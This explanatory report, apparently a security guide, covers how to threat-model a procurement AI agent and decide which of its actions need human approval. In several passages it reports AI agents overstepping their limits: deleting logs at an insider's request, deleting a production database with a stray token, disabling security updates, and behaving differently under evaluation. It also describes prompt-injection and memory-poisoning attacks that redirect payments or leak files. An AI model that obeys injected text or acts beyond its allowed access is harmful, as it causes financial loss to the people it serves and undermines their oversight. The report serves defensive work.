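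ETSI is similarly demanding about human oversight. In its example, a chatbot can schedule appointments and order office supplies. These actions have low to moderate impact, so staff only need to be able to cancel them afterwards. The same chatbot's personalised packages for customers carry high legal and reputational risks, so an operator has to approve each one first. A payment should also need approval first, because it is harder to undo than a stationery order.

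ETSI also warns against interfaces that condition people to click an approve button, and recommends regularly testing whether reviewers make the right decisions. If the manufacturer had put a few test invoices with altered account numbers in the queue, it would have learned that its clerk approved them.

The monitoring provisions are harder to apply to this fraud. "System actions" can reasonably include every tool call, and a first payment to a new account can count as "unexpected behaviour". But the causes ETSI gives as examples are data drift (a gradual change in the data a model receives) and data poisoning. An operator who follows those examples will monitor the quality of the model's outputs rather than who gets paid. Log analysis also tends to happen after the event, and preventing this fraud required someone to stop the payment before it was sent.

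The main weakness of the broad reading is that nobody has to adopt it. ETSI presents the guide's examples as only some of the ways to meet the provisions, and treats how to verify conformity as out of scope. A vendor that reads "functionality" loosely can still claim conformity. A buyer should therefore ask how the vendor described the agent's function when it assigned the permissions.

Even the broadest reading does not cover whom the agent is acting for. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the request came from outside the privileged IT group.

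Narrower permissions would prevent this if the agent never needed to delete logs. If its job included clearing old logs, it would need that permission, and the safeguard would have to depend on who was asking. ETSI's provision covers the AI system's permissions but does not mention those of the person making the request.

In October ETSI presented the standard as a baseline for agents, which is defensible if a baseline means a minimum to build on. The standard's scope includes agents based on generative AI, and most of its provisions apply to them directly.

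The emphasis on agents seems recent, though. ETSI did not mention them when it announced the standard in January. ETSI's *A world first* (2026), a magazine article from May, did not mention them either. It named data poisoning, model manipulation and adversarial attacks as the threats the standard addresses.

### How new the problem is

The gaps in the standard can be read in two ways. The first is that agents are ordinary IT systems, so existing cyber security extends to them. ASD's ACSC and its partners call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, operate over networks and face many of the same threats. Organisations can therefore apply principles they already know, such as identity management, continuous monitoring and defence in depth (overlapping controls that still protect the system if one fails).

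Two identity specialists at NIST make a similar case in the agency's *Back to the Future*. They find that early agent deployments repeat mistakes that have troubled identity management for decades, including shared credentials, long-lived keys and overly broad access. The PocketOS deletion fits their description well.

The other reading comes from an unnamed reader's comment under the NIST post: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." The comment offers no evidence, but ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. If the agent's job includes managing those updates, it needs that permission, so there is no excess permission to remove. The NIST post goes further and warns that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a vulnerability,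 or find forgotten credentials, to gain more access.

Defenders of the first reading can fairly reply that all this is true of people too. A bookkeeper with permission to draft payments can draft a fraudulent one. Companies dealt with that long ago by separating duties, requiring a second signature, and phoning a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. That phone call would have stopped the false invoice. Much of what EN 304 223 lacks is therefore already well known, though more from accounting than from IT security.

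A company can rely on an employee's training and judgement, and on the threat of dismissal. It can check a conventional program by reading the code. Neither approach works well for an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on identical prompts, and may change its behaviour when it is under evaluation. This makes a good test result weaker evidence of how the agent will behave later. Agents can also work faster than people can monitor them. The sensible response is to rely less on a single approval before deployment and more on software that checks each consequential action as it happens.

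So the first reading is mostly right about which controls to use, and the second is mostly right about where they have to apply. The table compares eight requirements. The model-centred column summarises ETSI's provisions, the action-centred column mainly follows the joint guidance, and the last column gives a judgement of how new each requirement is.

| Subject | Model-centred form | Action-centred form | New, or an old control on a new subject? |
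|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Protect models, training data and pipelines from unauthorised access | Give the agent the narrowest permissions on other systems and check them at every request | Old: least privilege |
| Delegated authority | None | Record who granted the agent its authority, and make the grant expire | Old: existing systems for delegating access already do this |
| Inputs | Check and sanitise data and inputs | Limit which actions a piece of text can trigger, according to how far its source is trusted | Partly new: ordinary software can keep data and commands apart, but a language model cannot do so reliably |
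| Outside components | Assess external models and components, and repeat evaluations before use | Let the agent call only approved tools, in approved versions | Old: lists of permitted software |
| Human oversight | Make outputs easy for people to assess | Block high-impact actions until a person approves, and never let the agent decide which actions those are | Old: payment approval |
| Records | Keep an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts | Record each tool call and the information behind it | Old: transaction logs |
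| Monitoring | Watch for changes in the model's performance | Compare the agent's current goal with the approved one before it acts | Largely new: conventional programs do not revise their own goals |
| Recovery | Restore a known good version of the model and its data | Delay or reverse the agent's actions in other systems | Old: payment holds and reversals |

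## Listing what an agent can do and how it could be misused

Payment holds and narrow permissions help only if someone has worked out where the agent needs them. Security engineers do this through threat modelling, in which they describe a system, list the ways it could cause a loss, and decide which to deal with first. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) complained that companies already had agents in production but no threat models for them. Their claim is based on conversations with security teams, and Huang designed one of the available threat-modelling methods, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

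### Whether the task needs an agent

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise checking whether an agent is needed, which the manufacturer can do by going through a purchase one step at a time. A database query can look up a contract by supplier number, simple subtraction can check that a budget covers £840, and accounting software has long been able to match invoices to orders. None of these steps needs a language model. One is probably needed to read supplier emails, because suppliers write in their own words, and to plan a purchase when the request names no supplier or price.

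In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. They think an agent's flexibility is worthwhile there because a clash often has no single solution. By the same reasoning, fixed software should compare the account numbers on an invoice and a contract, since the numbers either match or don't. Doshi and colleagues also prefer agents built for one task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent with a very wide scope. They accept that some high-stakes settings should have no agent at all.

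The manufacturer could end up with a much smaller agent that reads email and passes a few fields to a conventional program. Even if the manufacturer keeps the full agent because the vendor sells it as one product, it still knows which steps it could move to conventional software if they turn out to be dangerous.

### Drawing the workflow

Next, someone who knows the purchasing process and someone who knows the software should draw every step from the manager's request to the payment. They should record each connection, what the agent can do there, and who can put text into it.

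| Connection | What the agent can do | Who can put text into it | What leaves or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff requests | Read | Employees | Nothing |
| Supplier mailbox | Read and send | Anyone with an email address | Orders and replies leave the company |
| Contract repository | Search and read | Company staff, and suppliers who drafted clauses | Nothing |
| Agent memory | Read and write | The agent, from anything it has read | Notes that affect later purchases |
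| Finance department's agent | Ask about budgets | That agent, from anything it has read | A budget question |
| Accounting system | Create draft payments | Finance staff and the payment software | A draft payment |

Hostile text can reach the agent most easily through the mailbox. The agent could then cause harm through the mailbox or the accounting system, so the paths from incoming email to actions in either system deserve the most attention.

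Doshi and colleagues point out that a tool's output can influence everything the model does afterwards. Once the agent has opened a supplier's email, the drawing should mark its later actions in that task as untrusted too. Security engineers call this taint tracing. The agent's memory carries the taint into later tasks. The note about cartons of twenty may have come from a supplier's email, but by the next order it looks like the company's own knowledge.

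An attacker can use a single tool both to give an agent malicious instructions and to get data out. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting service GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents in a public code change. A diagram with a single box for GitHub would not show that route, so each action needs its own line in the list.

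Credentials also belong on the drawing, including those nobody meant the agent to have. A coding agent deleted PocketOS's database with a token stored on the user's machine, and a drawing of the agent's intended connections would have left that token out. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that tools may act outside the area the operator monitors and may load new software packages while they run, both of which are easy to overlook.

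### Capabilities rather than products

The Singapore addendum sorts an agent's abilities into cognitive, interaction and operational capabilities, a scheme it took from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out autonomously with its tools and resources. It uses capabilities rather than individual tools as its categories because many products do the same job, while one product can allow many different actions. Separate rules for every product would soon be out of date.

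- **Cognitive:** planning, delegating to other agents, and choosing tools.
- **Interaction:** conversation, handling images and sound, official communication, business transactions, internet search, operating a computer through its screen, and connecting to other software.
- **Operational:** running code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

The procurement agent plans purchases, chooses tools, reads and writes data, and connects to other software. Its emailed orders count as official communication because they represent the company to an outsider and no person checks them first. The draft payment is harder to classify because Khoo and colleagues describe business transactions as ones the system executes, and here a clerk completes the payment. But the clerk released the money in the false-invoice fraud, so the company should list the capability as if the agent completed payments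 itself.

The agent can't run code, browse the web or change system settings. The company can set aside threats that depend on those abilities if it has checked the agent's actual permissions, not just the vendor's description of them.

Khoo and colleagues argue that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, especially when those capabilities have a large impact. The impact matters more than the number of capabilities. For example, an agent that can only send money could do more damage than one with six ways of reading public documents. The taxonomy also leaves out where hostile text comes from, so it has to be used with the drawing.

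### The threat lists

Once the company has listed the agent's capabilities, it can work out how each might go wrong. ASD's ACSC and its partners divide the risks into five classes:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or someone else acts under its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for instance because the system checks permissions only when it starts.
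- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it.
- **Structure:** a failure spreads through the connections between agents, tools and outside components.
- **Accountability:** nobody can establish what caused an action or who is responsible for it.

These classes help divide up the work, since a different team will often have to fix each one. They are less useful for counting threats because they overlap, and a manager who counted entries by class could record the attack in the agencies' own procurement scenario four times. The agencies put it under privilege because the agent had too much access. But the organisation had also reviewed permissions only once, which is a configuration fault. Other agents trusted the procurement agent's output without checking it, which is a structural fault, and the logs looked legitimate, which is an accountability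 problem.

OWASP's list for agents is more specific. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, gives the names of its ten entries:

1. **Agent goal hijack:** hostile text changes what the agent is trying to do.
2. **Tool misuse and exploitation:** the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. **Identity and privilege abuse:** the agent reuses, leaks or extends access that it has inherited.
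4. **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities:** a tool, prompt or other outside component is compromised.
5. **Unexpected code execution:** the agent runs code that nobody meant it to run.
6. **Memory and context poisoning:** an attacker plants false information that the agent later relies on.
7. **Insecure inter-agent communication:** someone reads, changes or fakes messages between agents.
8. **Cascading failures:** one error spreads through connected agents and systems.
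9. **Human-agent trust exploitation:** people accept harmful output because they trust the agent too much.
10. **Rogue agents:** an agent acts outside its intended scope or ignores the rules set for it.

OWASP (2025) linked several entries to real cases when it launched its agentic list. It put EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data, under goal hijack, and a case involving Amazon's assistant Q under tool misuse. Microsoft drew the general lesson that agents usually fail by causing bad outcomes rather than by producing bad output. The agentic list fills much of a gap that the six cyber agencies see in OWASP's older list for language models, which they say concentrates on weaknesses in the model and may miss attacks specific to agents.

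MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's method, divides threats by where they occur in the technology. Huang designed it because he found older methods inadequate for agents (*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, 2025). One of them, Microsoft's STRIDE, has six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point, but argues that it doesn't address agents' unpredictable decisions or interactions between agents.

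The original MAESTRO has seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks, the toolkits from which developers build agents
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across the others
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and business applications

Going through the layers in turn makes it harder for an engineer to forget one. But Huang puts tool misuse, goal manipulation, impersonation and agents' denial of their own actions all in the seventh layer. A company that buys its agent will find most of its concerns there, and can do little about several of the other layers except question the vendor.

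The Cloud Security Alliance released *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which has ten layers, for open peer review in June. The Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the architecture behind them. The first three layers cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, the next four cover agency, environment and execution, and the last three cover governance and accountability. Because the method is changing, a contract that mentions MAESTRO should name the version.

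Khoo and colleagues find MAESTRO and similar methods highly complex, especially for developers without security training. They made this criticism while introducing their own framework, but it seems fair for a small manufacturer.

The false invoice with the criminal's account number appears in every scheme.

| Scheme | Where the false invoice falls | Best use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five risk classes | Behaviour, configuration and accountability | Deciding who should fix what | Detail: the classes are too broad for a checklist |
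| Capability taxonomy | Business transactions; file and data management | Finding out what the agent could do | Who might misuse a capability, and how |
| OWASP's ten risks | Memory poisoning, tool misuse and trust exploitation | Checking for known kinds of attack | Harm from an action that the agent fails to take |
| MAESTRO, first version | Data operations and agent ecosystem | Reviewing an agent that the company builds itself | Losses that occur when every layer works as designed |

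The capability taxonomy and OWASP's list together cover most of what the manufacturer needs, so it doesn't have to use all four. The five classes can then help it assign the work. A vendor that builds agents has more reason to use MAESTRO than the manufacturer does.

### When every component works

No component was broken in the false-invoice fraud. ASD's ACSC and its partners say that the risks of agent systems often come from interactions between components. To find these risks, they recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles.

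STPA was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands sent and the feedback returned. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a hazard in some situation. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

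*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. They apply to the procurement agent's command to create a draft payment as follows:

- **The agent doesn't give the command.** It overlooks a genuine invoice, and the supplier stops delivering.
- **The agent gives the command and it causes harm.** The draft names a criminal's account.
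- **The timing or order is wrong.** The agent drafts the payment before the warehouse has confirmed delivery.
- **The duration is wrong.** The agent still has access to the payment tool after the order is closed.

Most readers of OWASP's list would find the second case, but probably not the first. The diagram of controls and feedback also shows the weakness behind the fraud. The clerk is supposed to control the agent, but her main feedback is a note the agent wrote, and a better email filter would not change that.

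Doshi and colleagues applied STPA to their calendar agent, which could list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's coworkers why, which reveals the user's medical condition even though there is no attacker and each tool works correctly.

To anticipate such a leak, they listed the people affected and what each of them valued, then identified the losses each could suffer. The user values privacy and the colleagues value timely notice, so the losses are a leak and a delay. From these they derived two requirements. The agent must tell attendees promptly about any change, and it must leave private information out of the email unless the user authorises it. These requirements are in tension, because an agent that sent no email would never leak anything but would also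 fail to tell attendees about changes.

They then wrote the requirements as exact rules and tested them in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. This is encouraging, but Alloy searched only sequences of limited length in a model of the agent, and the researchers had not yet built software that enforces the rules on a running agent.

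STPA takes time, and the result depends on whether the analysts think of the right losses. The six agencies discuss STPA in their chapter on future risks, separate from their advice on deployment. The manufacturer could reasonably limit the analysis to drafting a payment and sending an email, the two actions that matter most.

### Five threats to the procurement agent

The Singapore addendum puts much of this into a workable order. The system owner starts with a risk assessment, then maps the workflow and looks for places where an attacker could get in. The addendum's case studies apply this method to whole systems. The client onboarding case is the closest to purchasing, because in both an organisation acts on documents supplied by an outsider. The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore praised the case studies in its comments on the draft (AmChamSG, 2026). It also welcomed the confirmation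 that the addendum is voluntary, which means the manufacturer can use the parts that suit it.

Two routes in the mapping stand out, one from the supplier mailbox to the accounting system and one from the mailbox back out through email. The company then has to describe each threat precisely. Khoo and colleagues require every entry in a risk register to name a part or capability of the system, a way it fails and the resulting hazard. They recognise three kinds of failure: the agent goes wrong by itself, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. "Prompt injection" would not be a complete entry because it leaves out what the agent does and what the company loses.

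They also suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps the register short but could exclude an attack that nobody has published yet. The company could list such ideas separately and revisit them at each review.

The register below ranks threats by how easily they could happen, how much they could cost and whether the company could undo the damage.

| Rank | Threat | Capability or part, and failure | Reason for the rank |
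|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A false invoice leads the agent to draft a payment to a criminal | Business transactions; manipulation | Anyone can send an email, criminals already target email agents with fake invoices, and the money is hard to recover |
| 2 | A false account number in memory redirects later payments | Memory; manipulation | One success affects many invoices, but each loss still requires a payment |
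| 3 | An attacker takes over a connected tool and uses the agent's access | Tools; malfunction | The attacker could reach email, contracts and payments, but must first break into a tool |
| 4 | The agent emails confidential contract prices to an outsider | Official communication; manipulation or agent error | The company can't take back a leak, but it would probably cost less than a series of false payments |
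| 5 | The agent orders the wrong goods or overlooks an invoice | Planning; agent error | Probably the most frequent problem, but usually cheap and reversible |

No published figures show how often these incidents happen with procurement agents, so the ranking is a judgement. The second and third risks are close. A compromised tool should rank higher if the agent can release payments or if many tools have access to its credentials. A defence supplier might rank the leak of contract terms first.

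The ranking also depends on the agent's current connections. If the vendor adds a web search tool, hostile text can reach the agent from any public page, and the agent has another way to leak contract prices. The manufacturer should redraw the workflow before it turns that tool on.

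## Deciding how much an agent may do without human approval

With its threats ranked, the manufacturer has to decide which actions the procurement agent may take alone and which need a person's approval. Under most guidance, the more an agent does without a person, the stronger the other controls around it should be. Wallsten and Lam found that comments to NIST from Docusign, Intuit, Okta and ServiceNow called for human oversight to increase with an agent's autonomy and with the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, warned of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without passing any checkpoint.

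### Scales of autonomy

An autonomy level grades how much an agent may do before a person must approve or step in. Engineers graded automation this way long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for ranking the risks of agents that a company builds for itself, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry has a similar scale for driving automation.

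Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays. For a helmet purchase, they would look like this:

1. **Operator:** the warehouse manager plans the purchase, and the agent looks up a contract when she asks.
2. **Collaborator:** she and the agent divide the steps between them, and she can take over any of the agent's steps.
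3. **Consultant:** the agent plans and carries out the purchase but asks for her preferences along the way.
4. **Approver:** the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that she must sign off.
5. **Observer:** the agent does everything, and she can only read the logs or use an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

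No single scale of agent autonomy has become standard. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one by Morris and colleagues in which level 3 means that the AI and the person collaborate as equals, which is closer to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The word "consultant" describes the AI on one of these two scales and the user on the other. A contract that limits an agent to "level 3" therefore has to name the scale.

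In November 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) assigned security controls to each level in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*. The matrix has four scopes, and the table lists some of the controls for each.

| Scope | What the system may do | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Read data along a fixed path after a person starts it | Read-only permissions, input checks, activity logs |
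| 2. Prescribed agency | Make a change once a person has approved it | Identity checks on approvers, a gateway that blocks unapproved actions, a record of each decision |
| 3. Supervised agency | Finish a task that a person started, without further approval | Authentication of the agent itself, isolated tool calls, full logs of its actions |
| 4. Full agency | Start work by itself and run continuously | Continuous identity checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, automatic containment |

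A companion page, AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, illustrates all four scopes with a meeting scheduler. In scope 1, the agent finds a free time and a person books the meeting. In scope 2, the agent books it after a person approves, and in scope 3, it books without asking for approval. In scope 4, the agent reads the notes of one meeting and arranges the next without anyone requesting it.

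AWS lists "self-adjusting boundaries" among the controls for scope 4, but ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. A company can follow both if separate software adjusts the boundaries and the agent cannot influence that software.

These schemes grade different things. Feng and colleagues grade an agent with a given set of tools in a given setting, while AWS grades the design of a whole system. The Singapore addendum applies to whole workflows. The six agencies' joint guidance has no numbered levels and recommends that organisations classify individual actions.

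### One agent in four scopes

A single purchase by the procurement agent involves all four AWS scopes. The agent only reads when it searches the contract repository, which fits scope 1. The clerk gives approval before any money moves, which is typical of scope 2. After the manager's request, the agent emails the order without approval, which fits scope 3. When an invoice arrives, the agent starts again without a request, which fits scope 4.

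If the manufacturer grades the agent by its highest scope, it will pay for elaborate monitoring of contract searches. If it chooses scope 2 because a clerk releases the money, it will overlook the emailed orders, which nobody checks. The same tool can also be harmless in one task and dangerous in another. For example, the agent uses the same mailbox to confirm a delivery date and to send out confidential prices.

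Access can also matter more than autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day without supervision but can do very little harm because it can only use a calculator. In the PocketOS deletion, too, the token's access mattered more than the agent's autonomy.

AWS also makes this distinction, using "agency" for what a system is able and permitted to do and "autonomy" for how freely it acts within those limits. But both increase together across its four scopes, from none to full, so the calculator agent, whose autonomy suggests scope 4 but whose access suggests scope 1, does not fit neatly into any of them.

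One could reasonably reply that autonomy levels were only meant to help people choose controls. In a separate post, AWS recommends a "security box" around the agent, made of fixed rules about which tools, operations and data it can reach. An attacker cannot bypass these rules by manipulating the model, and the agent's scope determines how rigorous they should be. On this view, a company should restrict access first, then use the autonomy level to decide how much more protection the remaining access needs.

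Another problem is that an agent's autonomy can rise without a formal decision or any change to its design documents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users by default before it ran commands or changed files, but they could turn on automatic approval. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that new users did so in about 20% of sessions, and that users gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

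Part of that rise may be justified. The Decoder attributed it to growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. They may have replaced approval of every step with more selective supervision, although The Decoder described the increase in interruptions as small.

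Interrupting an agent is a sensible way to supervise it when it codes for forty minutes on files a programmer can inspect and restore. It is much less useful for a payment, which may go through before anyone reacts.

Few companies may be able to notice such drift. Drawing on conversations and industry surveys, a writer for the Cloud Security Alliance roughly estimated that most organisations with agents have no formal classification of autonomy and do not enforce limits on it in software. Autonomy levels are still worth using because, as the same writer points out, a company without them has no common vocabulary for explaining to its board or insurer what its agents do.

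Levels probably work best as a ceiling. Feng and colleagues propose certificates in which an outside body would state the highest level allowed for an agent with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. A certificate would lapse if any of these changed, for example if the developer added a tool that can edit a database. The manufacturer can apply the same rule internally by recording a maximum level for the agent and reviewing it whenever the vendor makes a change.

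Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure an agent's level. Testers first run the agent without help, then add more user involvement in each round until it reaches a set success rate. This shows how much help the agent needs to finish its tasks, but it is a poor guide to how much supervision the agent should have. A payment agent might complete every test alone and still need a person's approval because a rare mistake could be expensive.

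### Grading each action

The procedure from ASD's ACSC and its partners avoids some of these problems by starting with actions. The organisation classifies each action by its potential impact, likelihood and whether someone can reverse it, then chooses safeguards to match. The agencies provide no scoring formula, so the manufacturer must make its own judgements. The ratings below are illustrative, and "likelihood" means the chance that the action goes wrong through error or attack.

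| Action | Impact | Likelihood | Reversible? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the contract repository | Low | Moderate | Nothing to reverse | No approval |
| Email an order under £1,000 at the contract price | Low | Moderate | Usually, until the goods ship | No approval, but a daily spending limit |
| Draft a payment to a registered account | Moderate | Low | Yes, until the clerk releases it | Clerk releases the money |
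| Draft a payment to a new account | High | High | Rarely, once the money has gone | Hold until finance has phoned the supplier |
| Email contract terms to an outsider | High | Moderate | No | Approval by the contract's owner |
| Save new bank details in agent memory | High | High | Yes, if somebody notices | Block |

Without the daily limit on orders, anyone who knew the approval threshold could stay below it by splitting a £9,000 purchase into ten orders of £900.

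Likelihood is the hardest of the three to rate. A company can estimate how often an agent picks the wrong contract, but an attacker will look for whichever action the company has guarded least, including one that has never gone wrong. The agencies also advise requiring prior approval for any high-impact action, and they make no exception for unlikely failures. The safest way to follow both pieces of advice is to require approval for every high-impact action and use likelihood only to decide which other actions need it.

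The agencies also want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when approval is needed. This matters because, as Feng and colleagues explain, an agent instructed to seek approval before taking consequential actions may fail to identify them. The model in the false-invoice fraud, for example, would not have flagged its action as needing approval.

The agent may still ask for help in other cases, and the agencies recommend that it stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. The manufacturer can let the agent add approval requirements to the list but not remove any.

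### Widening autonomy in stages

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually gives an agent more access and independence while people continue to oversee it. The organisation continuously evaluates the agent to decide whether to expand its role or reduce it after failures. The agencies also want safeguards to stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving into higher-risk work by itself, so a person has to authorise each new stage.

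The manufacturer could start by having someone approve every order and payment. If that goes well, it could let the agent send orders under £1,000 to registered suppliers at contract prices without approval, and later larger repeat orders. A person would still approve every payment to a new account at every stage.

The agencies do not specify how long each stage should last, but simple statistics can help. An agent that makes no mistakes in 300 orders could still have a true error rate of about 1%, because an agent with that rate would complete 300 orders without a mistake roughly one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, after *n* flawless actions the error rate is probably below 3/*n*.

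At 20 orders a day, 300 orders take 15 working days. Showing that the agent is 99.9% reliable would take about 3,000 flawless orders, or 150 working days. Wallsten and Lam report that researchers at Princeton asked for reliability between 99.9% and 99.999% in critical infrastructure. At the manufacturer's pace, showing 99.999% reliability would take 300,000 flawless orders, or about 60 years. A helmet buyer can accept a higher error rate, but a few weeks of good results are not enough to justify removing approval from irreversible actions.

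These calculations also hold only if conditions stay the same. A new model version can behave differently on the same order, so the count should restart when the vendor installs one. A clean record is also weak evidence that the agent can resist fraud, because criminals may not have tried to deceive it yet.

The company should decide in advance which events will reduce the agent's autonomy, since a team that depends on an agent will be reluctant to restrict it. The agencies recommend rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The manufacturer could return the agent to the first stage whenever it drafts a payment to an unregistered account, and keep it there until someone has found the cause.

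### What people catch when they approve

Human approval is most useful when an action is rare, has serious consequences and is hard to undo, and when the reviewer has time to check it and information that the agent did not supply. The joint guidance gives system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records as examples. The agencies also want organisations to hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Few such requests arise in a normal day, so a reviewer can check each one carefully.

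Requiring human approval for every action can weaken oversight. In August 2026, NIST warned that relying too heavily on human approval creates a severe risk of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep their work moving. NIST compared this with a known attack on login systems, in which an attacker sends so many login requests to a victim's phone that the victim eventually approves one. Someone who controls part of what an agent reads might similarly try to make it send a series of harmless approval requests before the harmful one.

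NIST is also concerned about accountability. When a reviewer is fatigued, the logs appear to show that a person authorised each action, although no one really considered it. This could be worse than having no approval step, because the company may blame the reviewer and leave the faulty process in place. Feng and colleagues' fourth level then becomes the fifth in practice, because a user who approves everything without considering it is only an observer.

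Coding agents provide the best measurements so far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described approval fatigue among the company's users, and the security newsletter Resilient Cyber reported in March 2026 that these users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

If 97% of requests are safe, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 97% of all requests, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. A better test is how reviewers handle requests known to be dangerous. Hyrax, a software development site, reported that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

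The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's performance did not decline. This is strong evidence of fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure. The low early rate suggests that many testers did not understand what they were approving or did not look closely from the start.

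The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier and a finance clerk may judge invoices better than testers judge computer commands. Anthropic made automatic mode the default for several of its plans in August, though Hyrax noted that large organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in.

Anthropic's decision is hard to reconcile with the joint guidance. On a strict reading, a classifier that decides which commands may run without human approval is an AI system deciding when approval is needed. On a looser reading, the designer made that decision by choosing and testing the classifier. The looser reading is reasonable for file edits that a programmer can undo. But a company should keep a fixed list of actions, including payments and deletions of live data, that need human approval regardless of the classifier's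 output.

People may be better at reviewing plans than individual steps. Hyrax reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but the rate suggests that users read the plans. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue. The agent lists its intended actions, a person approves the list once, and software should then stop the agent from doing anything else.

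A plan cannot include facts that the agent has not yet learned. When the manager approves a helmet purchase, the invoice does not exist yet, so her approval should cover "pay the supplier's registered account", not "pay the invoice". Anything outside those terms should go back to a person.

The approval request also needs careful design. In the false-invoice fraud, the clerk relied on the agent's own note. The payment software should instead show her the account on the draft payment next to the one in the supplier register and mark any difference. AWS recommends extra login checks for approvers, signed approval decisions and approvals that expire. The signature should cover the exact amount and account, so nobody can reuse the clerk's approval for another payment.

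An approval screen should also never ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent ask a person for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to obtain a user's credentials and then impersonate the user. The protocol's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information.

### Four hundred tool calls a day

Suppose the procurement agent now makes 400 tool calls a day. Most are searches, budget questions and routine notes, but 20 are costly or irreversible. Over 100 working days, it makes 40,000 calls, including 2,000 that are costly or irreversible. If 2% of those 2,000 calls and 1% of the rest are faulty, the agent makes 40 faulty calls that are costly or irreversible and 380 that are routine.

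The company can have a reviewer approve all 400 daily calls, at 15 seconds each, or only the 20 costly ones, at three minutes each. For the first option, we assume the reviewer catches 5% of faults, about the rate Anthropic's testers managed after 50 prompts. For the second, we assume 60% because the reviewer has more time and sees information from the supplier register, but nobody has measured this rate.

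| | Approve all 400 calls | Approve the 20 costly calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer time per day | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 hour |
| Costly faults missed in 100 days | 38 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Routine faults missed in 100 days | 361 of 380 | 380 of 380 |
| All faults missed | 399 | 396 |

Requiring human approval only for high-stakes calls cuts the number of missed faults in those calls by more than half and takes 40 minutes less each day than requiring it for every call. The total number of missed faults is almost the same. A reviewer who checked every call would catch 19 routine faults, such as a search for the wrong contract, but miss 22 more faults in the high-stakes calls.

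The result would hold even if the reviewer caught only 17% of the costly faults, the early-session rate in Anthropic's test, instead of the optimistic 60%. About 33 faults would then get through, still fewer than 38. The result would also hold if the list of costly calls were incomplete. If the list left out a fifth of them, the reviewer would never see 8 of the 40 faults and, at 60%, would miss about 13 of the other 32, for a total of 21.

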